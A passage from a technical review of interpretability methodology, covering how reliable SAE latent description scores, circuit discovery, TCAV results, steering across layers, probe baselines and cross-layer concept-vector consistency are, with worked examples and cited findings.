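Li and colleagues checked validity by arranging the surviving measures in a multitrait-multimethod table, a format psychologists introduced in 1959. The diagonal shows each measure's consistency, and the other cells show the correlations between measures. Correlations between measures of the same property test convergent validity, while those between measures of different properties test divergent validity.

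Faithfulness measures correlated more strongly with one another (average $\tau$ of about 0.5) than with readability measures (0.0 to 0.3), as they should. But a $\tau$ of 0.5 means that two faithfulness measures will rank a pair of latents in opposite orders about 25% of the time.

Noise can't explain much of this disagreement. The surviving measures all had consistencies above 0.9, so noise alone would still allow correlations of up to around 0.9. The measures must differ in what they respond to, which is plausible because removing a concept entirely can have a strong effect even when nudging it has a weak one. A claim about faithfulness should therefore specify the perturbation and the output it refers to.

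Some of the agreement between measures may not come from faithfulness. Measures that shared a perturbation or a way of recording the output agreed more than the others. The scores for the predicted word and the correct word also agreed closely, but a well-trained model often predicts the correct word, so the two scores measure nearly the same thing. Agreement between measures that share neither the perturbation nor the way of recording the output is better evidence of a common property, and it must be lower than the average across all pairs.

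Conclusions about validity also depend on how the researcher groups the measures beforehand. Input-side and output-side readability correlated at less than 0.15. Li and colleagues treat them as two distinct properties, so the low correlation supports their grouping. A researcher who treated readability as one property would count the same result as a failure of convergent validity.

Li and colleagues repeated the analysis at layers 1 and 5 of Pythia-70M and at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, and found similar results. Consistency across subsets was slightly better in the deeper layers.

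### Four choices in scoring a latent's description

The unreliability of the simulation score matters because most evaluations of SAE latents rely on language models to write and score descriptions. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tested four such scores (simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity) on SAEs from layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 16 of Apertus-8B, a multilingual model. Purity measures whether a latent's strongest activations fall on passages that a judge has marked as expressing the described concept.

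Each experiment varied one choice for up to 267 latents:

- **Corpus:** the Pile (the mixed text on which the SAEs were trained), C4 (web text), Wikipedia or GitHub code.
- **Draw:** five random selections of 10 passages from the 100 that activate the latent most.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini as the model that writes the description.
- **Paraphrase:** the original description or one of three rewordings.

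Gemini Flash did all the scoring. The ICCs show how far each score distinguished the same latents when the choice changed (Pythia-160M first, then Apertus-8B):

| Choice varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
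| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a description barely affects detection scores on Pythia-160M (ICC 0.82), but drawing new passages reduces the ICC to 0.18. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a researcher would need to average about 14 draws to raise the ICC from 0.18 to 0.75, assuming independent errors.

Detection scores repeat poorly partly because they are coarse in this setup. The judge classifies 10 activating and 10 non-activating passages, so each passage is worth 0.05. An ICC of 0.18 implies that the stable differences between latents have a standard deviation of only about 0.02, less than half a passage. Using more test passages should make the scores more repeatable.

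Fuzzing did badly even under paraphrase, and the paper advises against relying on it alone. By contrast, Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing followed human ratings better than detection did. However, average fuzzing scores in these experiments were mostly between 0.51 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. If hardly any description does better than guessing, there is little stable difference between descriptions to measure, so the result may reflect this setup more than fuzzing in general.

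### Stable averages and unstable shortlists

An ICC is a ratio of variances, but it can come out below zero because researchers estimate the variance between items by subtraction, as in the example with four concepts, and the result can be negative. Over the five draws on Pythia-160M, the average simulation score was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. If each latent's passages had varied independently, an average over 239 latents should have moved by only about 0.02, so something common to all the latents in a draw must have changed, perhaps the test passages. The version of the ICC that the paper applies to draws counts such a shift as error, which may explain why simulation's ICC was negative.

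A shift common to all latents wouldn't change their order, but the order changed too. To measure this, the paper compares the $k$ highest-scoring latents under two conditions using the Jaccard index (shared members divided by all members). If the two lists have $s$ latents in common, then

$$J = \frac{s}{2k-s}, \qquad J_{\text{chance}} = \frac{k}{2N-k}, \qquad \text{lift} = \frac{J}{J_{\text{chance}}}$$

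The chance value is roughly the Jaccard index of two random selections from $N$ latents. For top tens drawn from 250 latents, it is $10/490 \approx 0.02$. Two top tens that share five latents have a Jaccard index of $5/15 \approx 0.33$, so their lift is about 16.

On Pythia-160M, the ten latents with the highest detection scores in one draw had, on average, fewer than one latent in common with the top ten from another draw. That is a lift of 2.1, or 2.1 times the overlap expected by chance. The lift for simulation was 0.8, slightly worse than chance. Under paraphrase, the top tens for detection had about nine latents in common, a lift of 43.

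Average detection scores stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 over all five draws, even though the rankings of individual latents changed, and the paper finds that stable averages hide unstable rankings in this way. It describes averages as stable under most conditions, but across draws this is true of detection and not of simulation or purity. Detection may be steady enough for a researcher who wants the average quality of an SAE, but one who picks the ten best latents for steering or for inspection by hand would mostly pick different ones after a new draw.

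Comparing the descriptions doesn't reveal the problem either. For one latent, all five draws led to nearly identical descriptions about algebraic equations and variables, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The detection score was 0.65 every time.

### Differences between SAE architectures

Researchers often use these scores to decide which SAE architecture is best, so the variation should be compared with the differences between architectures. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tested three architectures. On Pythia-160M, the largest gap in average simulation score was 0.15, between 0.76 for a standard SAE and 0.60 for a Matryoshka SAE (which learns nested sets of latents). Two draws for the same SAE had differed by about 0.65. The ranking of the architectures also depended on the score used. The Matryoshka SAE came last on simulation but first on detection.

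The paper then splits the variance by source. On Pythia-160M, architecture accounted for at most 2% of it under any of the four scores. On Apertus-8B, architecture accounted for at most 3%, except under detection, where the paper reports 15% in its full results and 11% in its main text. The four pipeline choices together accounted for the rest.

These percentages somewhat overstate the problem. The five sources add up to 100%, which leaves no share for lasting differences between latents, so the percentages can't be shares of all the variation in scores. Comparing the sum of four sources with a single source also makes the four more likely to come out larger. And the share for corpus depends on which corpora the researchers picked, since source code and encyclopedia articles are bound to differ more than two samples of web text. The comparison between draws and architectures in the original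 units needs none of these assumptions and still shows a serious problem.

The paper acknowledges that some of the variation between corpora may reflect specialised latents rather than error. One latent was described as being about bacteria and infection on the Pile and about computer viruses on GitHub code, with simulation scores of 0.87 and 0.79. It may represent viruses in a broad sense, in which case changing the corpus revealed something real about it. The paper also reports that rankings disagree between the Pile and C4, where specialisation is a less convincing explanation because both are general web text. The corpus also limits which latents a researcher can score. Of the latents sampled from Pythia-160M, 258 were active somewhere in the Pile sample but only 215 in the Wikipedia sample.

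### A stability check and a reporting list

The paper proposes a check to run before interpreting any difference in scores. The researcher scores the same latents several times, varying only one choice, and computes the ICC and the top-$k$ lift. By default, that choice is the random draw, because it is easy to repeat and often the least stable. An ICC below 0.5 or a lift below 2 is a warning against comparing the scores with those in other papers. Passing both thresholds is a minimum requirement and does not show that the scores are valid.

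The threshold for lift is too lenient for anyone who needs a shortlist. With 239 latents and a top ten, a lift of 2 means fewer than one latent in common. Detection passed the threshold under new draws on Pythia-160M, and only the ICC revealed the problem. Reporting the number of shared latents alongside the lift would show how small the overlap is.

The paper also asks authors to report:

- the corpus, with its size and domain;
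- how many activating examples they used and how they selected them;
- the number of independent draws;
- the name and version of the explainer;
- at least one measure of stability.

The list leaves out the model that does the scoring, which the experiments held fixed. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a way of training SAEs, replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the judge, and the new scores correlated with the originals at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the SAE method. The judge therefore seems to matter less than the draw, though a correlation wouldn't show whether one judge was consistently stricter. Adding the judge's name to the list takes little effort.

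### Circuits found from resampled data

Instability can grow when a researcher turns many scores into one explanation. A circuit is a set of connections, or edges, inside a network that supposedly carries out a task, such as completing a date range with a later year. To score an edge $e$ on an input $x$, the researcher replaces the value passing along it with the value it would have had on an altered input $x_{\text{corr}}$, and records the change in the output $Y$:

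$$S(e, x, x_{\text{corr}}) = Y(x, M_e(x_{\text{corr}})) - Y(x, M_e(x))$$

Here $M_e$ is the value the edge carries. The researcher averages these scores over a dataset and keeps the highest-scoring edges.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, followed the variation through each of these steps. In GPT-2 small, exact scores for one edge typically had a standard deviation across inputs of about half their mean. For edge attribution patching, a fast approximation that uses gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. An edge has only one exact score for a given pair of inputs, so the variation in exact scores isn't measurement error. The edge may matter more for some inputs than for others. The variation becomes a source of error when a researcher estimates the average score from a limited dataset.

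Choosing edges by rank then magnifies small changes, because an edge just above the cutoff can easily drop below it. Across three language models and three tasks, Méloux and colleagues resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement (a bootstrap) and searched for the circuit again each time. The average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.56, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. The index was 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for reworded prompts, though the rewording figure covers only two of the tasks. A bootstrap is supposed to imitate new data, so it is surprising that new data changed the circuits less, and the exact figures deserve some caution.

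Changing the method had larger effects. In one version of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, two reasonable configurations produced circuits of six and nine edges for the same task, with only one edge in common (a Jaccard index of 0.07). On another task the index was 0.09, but those circuits had 10 and 28 edges, so it would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one. The two circuits in each pair were about equally good, or equally poor, at reproducing the model's answers.

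Méloux and colleagues say that instability is consistent with non-identifiability, meaning that no unique circuit exists, but doesn't prove it, since larger datasets or better approximations might make the circuits converge. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They also recommend reporting how the circuit changes with the settings and with the strength of the intervention.

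### Retraining the network

The tests so far have kept the network fixed, which suits a claim about that network, but supporting a claim about what networks of this kind learn requires testing several. Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, trained the same small network five times, with different seeds, to detect atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) in heart recordings. They computed TCAV scores for three concepts at three depths. To keep the concept vectors from simply encoding the diagnosis, they built the vectors only from recordings without atrial fibrillation.

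Each analysis used 200 concept vectors from resampled recordings. In the original network, results were significant for eight of the nine combinations of concept and depth. After retraining, four of the nine were significant in opposite directions in different networks, three replicated by the study's count, and two were inconclusive. One of the three doesn't quite meet the study's own rule for replication, because its result in the original network wasn't significant. The rule for a reversal was easier to satisfy, since it required an opposite result in only one of the four networks, but all four reversals had opposite results in at least two.

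The 200 vectors couldn't have revealed these reversals between networks, because they all came from the same trained network. They still show that the association is stable within that network. The networks may actually differ in how they use the concept. For example, irregular heartbeat timing raised confidence in atrial fibrillation in all five networks at the earliest of the three depths. At the middle depth, it significantly raised confidence in two networks and lowered it in two others. Jennah and colleagues don't estimate how common such reversals are, since they had only five networks of one design and one dataset.

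## Putting scores from different layers on one scale

Scores from two layers can mean different things even if each is perfectly repeatable. Suppose the researcher adds the same "striped" vector to the activations at layer 3 and then at layer 9, and the "zebra" output rises twice as much at layer 3. The network may rely more on stripes at layer 3, or the activations there may be smaller, so that the same vector changes them proportionally more. To find out which, she has to put the two results on a common scale.

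### Activations grow with depth

In a transformer, the residual stream usually gets longer as layers add to it. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains this with a simple model in which each of $L$ layers contributes an independent random vector $h_l$ of length 1. If these vectors have no preferred direction, the products between different layers average out to zero, which leaves

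$$\mathbb{E}\left\|\sum_{l=1}^{L} h_l\right\|^2 = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathbb{E}\|h_l\|^2 = L$$

The norm (length) of the total is therefore about $\sqrt{L}$, which is 2 after four layers and 4 after sixteen. Real layers aren't independent. Each computes its output from the residual stream, so the output often points partly in the same direction as the stream. According to *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), this can make the growth especially pronounced. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that the norm grew by a factor of 4.3 over the layers it analysed in GPT-2 small and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base, but only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B.

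Take two layers whose activations differ by the factor found in GPT-2 small, and add a steering vector of length 10 at each (the lengths themselves are invented):

| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the activation | 50 | 215 |
| Length of the steering vector | 10 | 10 |
| Fraction of the activation displaced | 20% | 4.7% |
| Vector length needed to displace 20% | 10 | 43 |

The fraction matters because many transformers rescale the activation to a standard size before each layer processes it. After rescaling, the steering vector mostly changes the activation's direction. A vector perpendicular to the activation turns it by about 11 degrees at the early layer and by less than 3 degrees at the late one. A larger effect at the early layer would therefore be weak evidence about stripes.

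*LayerRoPE* (2026) hypothesizes that networks learn to use the growth in activation length as a signal of depth. If so, rescaling every activation to the same length before training a probe discards information the network uses. Rescaling only the steering vector avoids this problem.

### Scaling an intervention by the activation norm

To displace the same fraction $c$ of the activation at every layer, the researcher gives the vector a length of 1 and multiplies it by the activation's norm:

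$$\tilde{a}_l = a_l + c\,\|a_l\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Nicolson and colleagues scaled the perturbation by the layer's average activation norm. This is simpler, but if an input's activation has an unusually large norm, the perturbation is small relative to it.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, use this formula and warn that equal fractions don't guarantee equal functional doses. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, steered the multiple-choice answers of four language models and split each steering vector into two perpendicular parts. One part lay within the few directions that most affected the model's choice between answer letters, and the other was the remainder. They stretched both parts to the length of the original vector and added each at the same layer. The first moved the model's preference between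 two letters by 0.39 on a probability scale, and the second by 0.003. Since vectors of equal length can have such different effects at one layer, equal fractions at two layers may not be equal doses.

The effect also needn't be proportional to the steering strength $c$. Wu and colleagues found that it rose with $c$, peaked at low to intermediate values, and then fell as strong steering degraded the output. The peak came at different strengths in different models, and it may also differ between layers. If the researcher uses a single value of $c$, she could be comparing one layer at its peak with another past its peak. She can avoid this by trying several strengths at each layer, using some concepts to choose the best strength and others to measure the effect.

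### Activations that share a direction

Similarity scores have a different problem. The activations at a layer may all point partly the same way, a condition called anisotropy. To see its effect, write each activation as $a = m + e$, where $m$ is the same for every input and $e$ varies independently between unrelated inputs. The cosine similarity of two unrelated inputs is then about

$$\frac{\|m\|^2}{\|m\|^2 + \|e\|^2}$$

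If the two parts are equally long, this comes to 0.5, although the inputs have nothing in common. At a layer with no shared part, it would be 0.

Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, measured the anisotropy of three image encoders as the average similarity between image embeddings. It was 0.07 in DINOv3, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.52 in CLIP. They then examined a score that rates an SAE latent by how similar an encoder's embeddings are for the images that activate it. The scores were highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3, the same order as the anisotropy.

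They compare encoders, but the same arithmetic applies to layers. If $m$ is larger at layer 9 than at layer 3, both striped and random photographs will score as more similar at layer 9. Subtracting the layer's average activation before computing similarities removes $m$. A concept vector computed as a difference of averages doesn't need this correction, because $m$ appears in both averages and cancels. However, subtracting the average doesn't correct for directions in which activations vary unusually widely, and these can distort scores that use the spread of the activations.

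### Dividing separation by spread

Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, proposes a score of this kind for following a concept through the layers. It divides the distance between the average activations of the two classes, $A$ and $B$ (such as striped and not striped), by the spread within the classes:

$$S(l) = \frac{\left\|\bar{a}_A^{(l)} - \bar{a}_B^{(l)}\right\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{tr}\,\Sigma_A^{(l)} + \text{tr}\,\Sigma_B^{(l)}\right)}}$$

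The trace $\text{tr}\,\Sigma$ is the total variance of a class over all directions. If every activation at a layer becomes 4.3 times longer, the numerator and denominator of $S$ both grow by a factor of 4.3, so norm growth alone can't change $S$.

The null baseline for $S$ is also about the same at every layer. With $n$ examples in each class and randomly assigned labels, $S$ is about $\sqrt{2/n}$. Henry used 250 pairs of texts per concept, which gives a baseline of about 0.09. In GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, the highest value among his seven concepts was 1.17, for "credibility" at layer 45.

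But he warns that two layers with equal values of $S$ can differ in how well a classifier could separate the classes. The reason is that $S$ uses the spread in all directions, while a classifier is mainly hampered by spread along the line between the two averages. In this invented example, both classes have the same bell-shaped spread:

| | Layer 3 | Layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the averages | 2 | 2 |
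| Variance along the line between them | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| Variance in all other directions | 3.75 | 0.25 |
| Separation score $S$ | 1 | 1 |
| Best possible accuracy | 98% | 70% |

In real models, $S$ can easily fall between two layers even though the concept is just as easy to read. A few "rogue" dimensions account for most of the variance in the residual stream, and $S$ falls if one of them grows. A score that used the full covariance matrix would avoid this, but computing it requires inverting a very large matrix estimated from relatively few examples, which tends to be unstable. Measuring a probe's accuracy on new examples is simpler.

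Henry adds a second quantity, coherence, which is the share of all variance that lies along the single most variable direction. High coherence with low separation suggests that something other than the concept dominates the layer. In the language model OPT-2.7B, coherence for "causation" peaked about a quarter of the way through the layers, while the deeper of the two main separation peaks came at 72%.

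How a researcher reads the separation curve can matter as much as its scale. Henry tested whether seven concepts reach their main peak in the same order in 29 models. The median rank correlation with the overall order was 0.05 when he picked each concept's main peak with a composite score, and 0.43 when he picked the tallest peak. He settled on the composite-score definition and reports that result as his main one. None of his seven advance predictions was confirmed. Testing the score by removing the concept vector is partly circular, because removal makes the numerator zero at that layer by construction, so only the effect on later layers is informative.

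### A floor and a ceiling for probe scores

Probe accuracy needs no correction for units, but the level a probe can reach without the concept varies. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes placing each score between two reference points. The floor is how well one can predict the property $T$ from a simple part of the input, $O$, such as the spelling of a place name. The ceiling is how well one can predict it from the full input, $I$:

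$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\text{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\text{Var}(T)}$$

Each is the share of the variance in $T$ that the best possible prediction would explain. Garg calls the gap between them the headroom. If a probe on the activations $H$ explains a share $R_H^2$, the normalised score is

$$U_H = \frac{R_H^2 - \rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2}$$

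A value of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple part of the input, and 1 means it recovers everything recoverable from the input.

Garg tested the method on small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. When he switched to data with more noise relative to the real differences between studies, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The score was 78% of the way from floor to ceiling before the switch and 82% after it. The raw score fell because the data had become less informative, while the network used them about as well as before.

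The floor can also be high. Earlier research found that probes could read the coordinates of places from the language model Llama-2. Garg predicted the coordinates of places around the world from short letter sequences in their names and reached a score of 0.61. The published probes still recovered 63% to 77% of the headroom above that floor. For places within New York City, the floor was 0.33 and the published scores were 0.22 and 0.36, so there is no good evidence that Llama-2 has a map of the city.

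Shuffling the labels is a weaker control because it also destroys any link between the spelling and the labels. Wu and colleagues read the latitude and longitude of 45 cities from 17 models, with scores of 0.43 to 0.68, and got nearly zero with shuffled labels. Garg's floor may not apply to their cities, but the near-zero scores don't rule out an explanation based on spelling.

Garg's method is less helpful for comparing layers. Both reference points depend only on the input, so for a given dataset they are the same at every layer, and normalising can't change which layer scores highest. To find out whether layer 9 is easier to read regardless of the concept, a researcher needs a floor for each layer, such as the accuracy at the same layer of an untrained network.

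The earlier example had invented accuracies for "wheeled" of 0.70 at layer 3 and 0.88 at layer 9, against 0.60 and 0.77 in the untrained copy. With a ceiling of 1, the normalised scores are

$$\frac{0.70 - 0.60}{1 - 0.60} = 0.25, \qquad \frac{0.88 - 0.77}{1 - 0.77} \approx 0.48$$

Training added 10 percentage points of accuracy at layer 3 and 11 at layer 9, but it removed 25% of the untrained copy's errors at layer 3 and 48% at layer 9. Both calculations are correct, so the researcher has to say whether her claim is about points gained or errors removed. The share of errors removed is also noisier, because the gain is divided by the untrained copy's small error rate. With 100 photographs behind each accuracy and independent errors, the 23-point difference between the two shares has a standard error of about 22 points.

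The normalised score is useless when the headroom (the gap between floor and ceiling) is close to zero. Garg shows that this happens when the simple part of the input is enough to predict nearly everything (the floor rises to the ceiling) or when the full input adds little predictive information (the ceiling falls to the floor). Underestimating the floor or the ceiling inflates the normalised score. Garg couldn't estimate a ceiling for most of the published language-model probes, so he set it to 1, which can only lower the score.

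### A trend that disappeared

The same problems arise when researchers compare models. Wu and colleagues examined whether concepts become easier to steer as models get larger. For each concept, such as Paris, they built a difference-of-averages vector from sentences about the concept and neutral sentences. They then added the vector to five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

The first experiment used a common, uncalibrated procedure. It kept the vector at its original length, used the same layer and coefficient throughout, and measured the probability of the first target word-piece. The effect grew steadily with model size. But the vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's, with no clear relation to model size, so the intervention's relative strength differed between models.

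In the calibrated procedure, Wu and colleagues scaled each push by the activation norm and measured the change in the log-probability of words for the target concept relative to words for a control, such as Paris against Tokyo. They chose the layer and strength on some of 24 concepts and tested them on the rest. Steering still worked in every model, but the effect rose by only 0.31 per doubling of model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73). They report no detectable trend and estimate that ruling out a slope of about 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

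The choice of layer strongly affected how many concepts passed all the tests. With the intervention fixed two-thirds of the way through each model, the share that passed was 0.50, 0.88, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, from the smallest model to the largest. Someone could easily have concluded that the pass rate collapses in larger models. When the researchers used a separate set of concepts to choose the layer and intervention strength, the shares were between 0.71 and 1.00, and every model did best at about 80% depth.

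It is less clear which correction removed the growth. Wu and colleagues say that any one of the three is enough. To separate the corrections, they compared raw with scaled units and a fixed with a selected operating point (the layer and strength). None of the four combinations showed a significant trend, but all four used the new readout. This suggests that changing the readout was enough, but not that changing the units alone would have been. The estimated slope was also no smaller after full calibration (0.31) than with raw units and a fixed operating point (0.22), so some growth may still exist even though the trend was not significant.

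### A difference between layers that remained

In the same audit, scaling the push to the full norm of the activation at each layer didn't equalize its effect across layers. The effect still rose with depth and peaked in the late layers of the four models shown.

Gao and colleagues found a more specific difference using models that classified behaviours as taboo, normal or expected by answering A, B or C. They used prompts in which C meant "expected" to build a vector that pushed answers towards "expected", and built similar vectors for other pairs of labels. Then they changed which letter stood for which category. If the vector controls the meaning, it should now favour whichever letter stands for "expected", but if it controls the letter, it should still favour C.

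They repeated this at four depths, each time rescaling the vector to the length it had at 75% depth. The effects are changes in the model's preference between two answers, on a probability scale:

| Depth | Effect with original letters | Effect on the old letters after reassignment | Lead of letter over meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.238 | 0.065 | −0.061 |
| 62.5% | 0.241 | 0.130 | 0.098 |
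| 75% | 0.305 | 0.215 | 0.236 |
| 87.5% | 0.171 | 0.160 | 0.208 |

Halfway through the models, the vectors followed the meaning slightly more than the letter. Later they followed the letter, and at the last two depths they did so in all four models. The 95% intervals are about ±0.01.

Gao and colleagues matched the lengths of the vectors, not the fractions they displaced. If activations in these models grow with depth, as they usually do, the push at 50% displaced a larger fraction than the one at 75%. Yet it had less than a third of the effect on the old letters, so norm growth probably doesn't explain the increase from 50% to 75%. The push at 50% wasn't too strong to work either, since it moved the original answers by 0.238. The fall between 75% and 87.5% is harder to interpret, because the push at 87.5% probably also displaced the smallest fraction. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge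 that matching lengths doesn't make the layers equally sensitive.

Rescaling tests whether norm growth explains a difference between layers. In the zebra example, the researcher would add the "striped" vector again, this time scaling it to the same fraction of the activation's norm at both layers. If layer 3 no longer shows the larger effect, the original result gives her no reason to think that the network relies more on stripes there. If layer 3 still shows the larger effect, she can set aside norm growth as the explanation, but the layer may still be more sensitive to any added vector, which she can check with random vectors of the same length.

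She should choose the scale before she sees the results, because several are defensible and they can give different answers, as they did for the "wheeled" accuracies. She should also report the depth of each intervention. Otherwise, a score that merely rises with depth could seem to predict which vectors steer well. Even on a common scale, layers 3 and 9 may support different conclusions about stripes.

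## Whether layers agree about the same concept

A test for stripes may give different results at two layers because the layers' "striped" vectors don't represent the same thing. In 2024, Nicolson and colleagues defined two such vectors as consistent if adding one at an earlier layer has the same effect on the network as adding the other at a later layer.

### When two vectors have the same effect

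Let $f$ be the part of the network between the two layers, so that it turns the earlier activation $a_1$ into the later activation $a_2 = f(a_1)$. The researcher can add $v_1$ to the earlier activation and let the network run, or she can add $v_2$ to the later activation directly. The vectors are layer-consistent if both routes lead to the same place for every input:

$$f(a_1 + v_1) = f(a_1) + v_2$$

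The rest of the network then receives identical numbers, so the output is identical too.

This definition is demanding because $v_2$ has to be the same for every input. Suppose $f$ acts on a single number and is a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Let $v_1$ be 1. Adding $v_1$ to an activation of 2 raises the output by 1, but adding it to −0.5 raises the output by only 0.5. Adding it to −3 doesn't change the output, so no single $v_2$ matches all three cases.

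Nicolson and colleagues proved that consistent vectors exist only if $f$ has the form

$$f(a) = g(a) + Ma + b$$

where $M$ is a matrix, $b$ is a constant and $g$ is periodic along the vector, meaning that $g(a + v_1) = g(a)$. They reach this result by differentiating the definition and integrating again, but there is a shorter route. If the vectors are consistent, choose any matrix with $Mv_1 = v_2$ and let $g(a) = f(a) - Ma$ (with $b$ set to zero). Then

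$$g(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2 - Ma - v_2 = g(a)$$

Conversely, adding $v_1$ to the activation changes any $f$ of this form by exactly $Mv_1$, so the vectors are consistent as long as $Mv_1$ isn't zero.

The condition restricts $f$ only along $v_1$. In other directions $g$ can take any shape, so a network could be strongly nonlinear overall and still have a pair of consistent vectors. Nicolson and colleagues think a trained network is unlikely to contain a periodic part whose period matches a concept vector. The remaining possibility is a network in which moving along the vector has the same effect whatever the input, which ReLUs also make unlikely.

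### Measuring the inconsistency

Since exact consistency is improbable, the useful question is how far two vectors are from it. The consistency error is the distance between the results of the two routes:

$$\epsilon = \left\| f(a_1 + v_1) - (a_2 + v_2) \right\|$$

Nicolson and colleagues scaled each push to about 1% of the layer's average activation norm. They compared the later layer's ordinary "striped" vector with several alternatives:

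- **Optimised vector:** the result of adjusting $v_2$ by gradient descent to make the error as small as possible.
- **Projected vector:** the earlier vector passed through $f$ by itself.
- **Random CAV:** a vector from a classifier trained to separate two sets of random images.
- **Random direction:** a vector of random numbers.

Near the end of ResNet-50, an image classifier, the optimised vector had the lowest error, though it was still above zero. The ordinary "striped" vector had a higher error than the optimised one but a lower error than the random CAVs. So the "striped" vectors at the two layers had more in common than random vectors, but were not equivalent.

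Some error remains after optimisation because inputs respond differently to the same push, and one vector can only match the typical response. When Nicolson and colleagues varied the strength of the later push, the lowest error they could reach changed little, so a mismatch in strength doesn't explain the remaining error. An ordinary vector therefore shouldn't be expected to reach zero error, and it is more informative to see where its error falls between those of the optimised and random vectors. In some comparisons, Nicolson and colleagues divided every error at a layer by the optimised vector's error, so that 1 was the best possible value.

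Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, measured the error across the layers of a vision transformer (a transformer that processes images) trained to recognise ten kinds of object. The error peaked at layers 5 and 6, then fell to its lowest value in the later layers. He suggests that the middle layers are separating the finer details of the concepts and that the later layers only refine them. Growth in activation norms would tend to increase the raw error with depth, so it probably doesn't explain the fall. However, Walker's formula makes each push as long as the average activation, whereas the earlier study used 1% of that length. Such a large push may take the network far from any activation it normally produces.

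Walker also compared CAVs with his own boundary vectors, which he builds from pairs of examples that lie close together on opposite sides of the boundary between two concepts. The boundary vectors were usually more consistent between layers, so consistency depends partly on how a researcher constructs the vector.

### Opposite conclusions from accurate probes

Inconsistent vectors matter because they can reverse a TCAV score. To see why, let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of $f$ at a particular photograph's activation. It describes how a tiny push at the earlier layer arrives at the later one. If the earlier layer affects the output only through the later layer, the chain rule gives

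$$\nabla h_{l_1} \cdot v_1 = \nabla h_{l_2} \cdot (J v_1)$$

The left side is the derivative that TCAV uses at the earlier layer, and the right side is the derivative at the later layer along $Jv_1$, the earlier vector carried forward. Using $Jv_1$ at the later layer would therefore reproduce the earlier TCAV score exactly. When the two layers give different scores for the same photographs, it is entirely because the later layer's own vector, $v_2$, differs from $Jv_1$.

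Nicolson and colleagues observed such differences in a small network trained on Elements, a dataset of artificial images. Each image contains several objects, each with a shape, a colour and a texture. The classes are combinations of these properties, such as "solid red squares". At every layer they used, probes identified shapes with more than 93% accuracy. But for "solid red squares", the TCAV score for "cross" suggested a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next. The positive result is more suspicious because a square can't be a cross, but the problem could not be detected from the probe accuracies alone.

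Layers also disagreed about photographs. In ResNet-50, probes for "striped" were over 96% accurate at every layer tested. A late layer's scores suggested that stripes made "tiger" and "leopard" more likely, while earlier layers' scores suggested no sensitivity to stripes. But leopards have spots, so the late layer's vector may stand for animal markings in general. Its scores are therefore not necessarily more trustworthy just because it is closer to the output.

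### Counting the layers on each side of the baseline

To find out how common such contradictions are, Nicolson and colleagues counted how many layers had a TCAV score above the null baseline, which is the average score of random CAVs at that layer. With $L$ layers, their agreement score is

$$S = \left| 2\left( \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{TCAV}_{c,k,l} > \text{TCAV}_{r,k,l}\right] - 0.5 \right) \right|$$

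where $r$ stands for the random CAVs. If 6 of 8 layers are above the baseline, then $S = |2(0.75 - 0.5)| = 0.5$. If only 2 are above it, the score is also 0.5, because the formula measures agreement in either direction. A score of 1 means that all the layers are on the same side, and 0 means that they split evenly.

| | Elements | ImageNet (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of class and concept | 690 | 96 |
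| Mean agreement | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Share at 0.5 or below | 23% | 14% |
| Share at exactly 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

An average of 0.868 looks reassuring, but even layers with random results would score above 0. If each of 8 layers is above or below its baseline by an independent coin flip, the expected agreement is

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \sum_{k=0}^{8} \left|\frac{2k}{8} - 1\right| \binom{8}{k} \frac{1}{2^8} = \frac{70}{256} \approx 0.27$$

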